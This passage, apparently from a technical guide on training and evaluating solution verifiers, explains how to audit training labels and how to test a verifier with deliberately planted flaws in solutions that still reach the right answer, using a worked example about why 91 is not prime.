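| Group | What to count |
|---|---|
| Kept, rejects the solution | Critiques whose stated fault does not exist |
| Kept, approves the solution | Solutions that contain a real flaw |
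| Discarded, rejects the solution | Critiques that found a real fault |
| Discarded, approves the solution | Solutions that are in fact valid |

The first count gives the share of training rejections whose critiques are unsound. The second shows which flaws the verifier is learning to accept. The last two reveal label errors that someone reading only the training set would miss. The developer can estimate $a$ and $d$ by weighting the counts by the size of each group, then compare the two for each common kind of flaw.

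**Developers can test a verifier on solutions that have right answers but known flaws.** ProcessBench's 521 solutions are ready to use for mathematics. For other material, a developer can plant flaws in valid solutions. *PRMBench* (2025) does this by giving a language model a problem, its answer, a correct solution and a type of error to introduce, and telling it to keep the result plausible. One of its error types is redundancy, which many developers wouldn't count as a flaw, so the types need to match the standard the verifier is supposed to apply.

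For this test, the altered solution must also keep the right final answer. For example, a valid argument that 91 is not prime because it equals 7 × 13 could be changed to say that 91 is not prime because no number ending in 1 is prime. The conclusion is still true, but the new reason is false, since 31 is prime. A person should check each altered solution.

The test should also include the original solutions, because otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score. The verifier should get credit for a pair only if it accepts the original, rejects the altered version and names the planted flaw. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result on them is weaker evidence than a good result on a solver's own mistakes.

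A verifier's pattern of failures helps locate the problem in its training data. If it catches flaws in solutions with wrong answers but misses them in solutions with right answers, the likely cause is labels that depend on the final answer. If it rejects valid solutions mainly on hard problems, the developer should first check whether the completion model used for rollouts was too weak or the data had too few difficult correct examples. If its verdicts are accurate but it names faults that don't exist, the developer should check the critiques in the training data, because better labels won't help.
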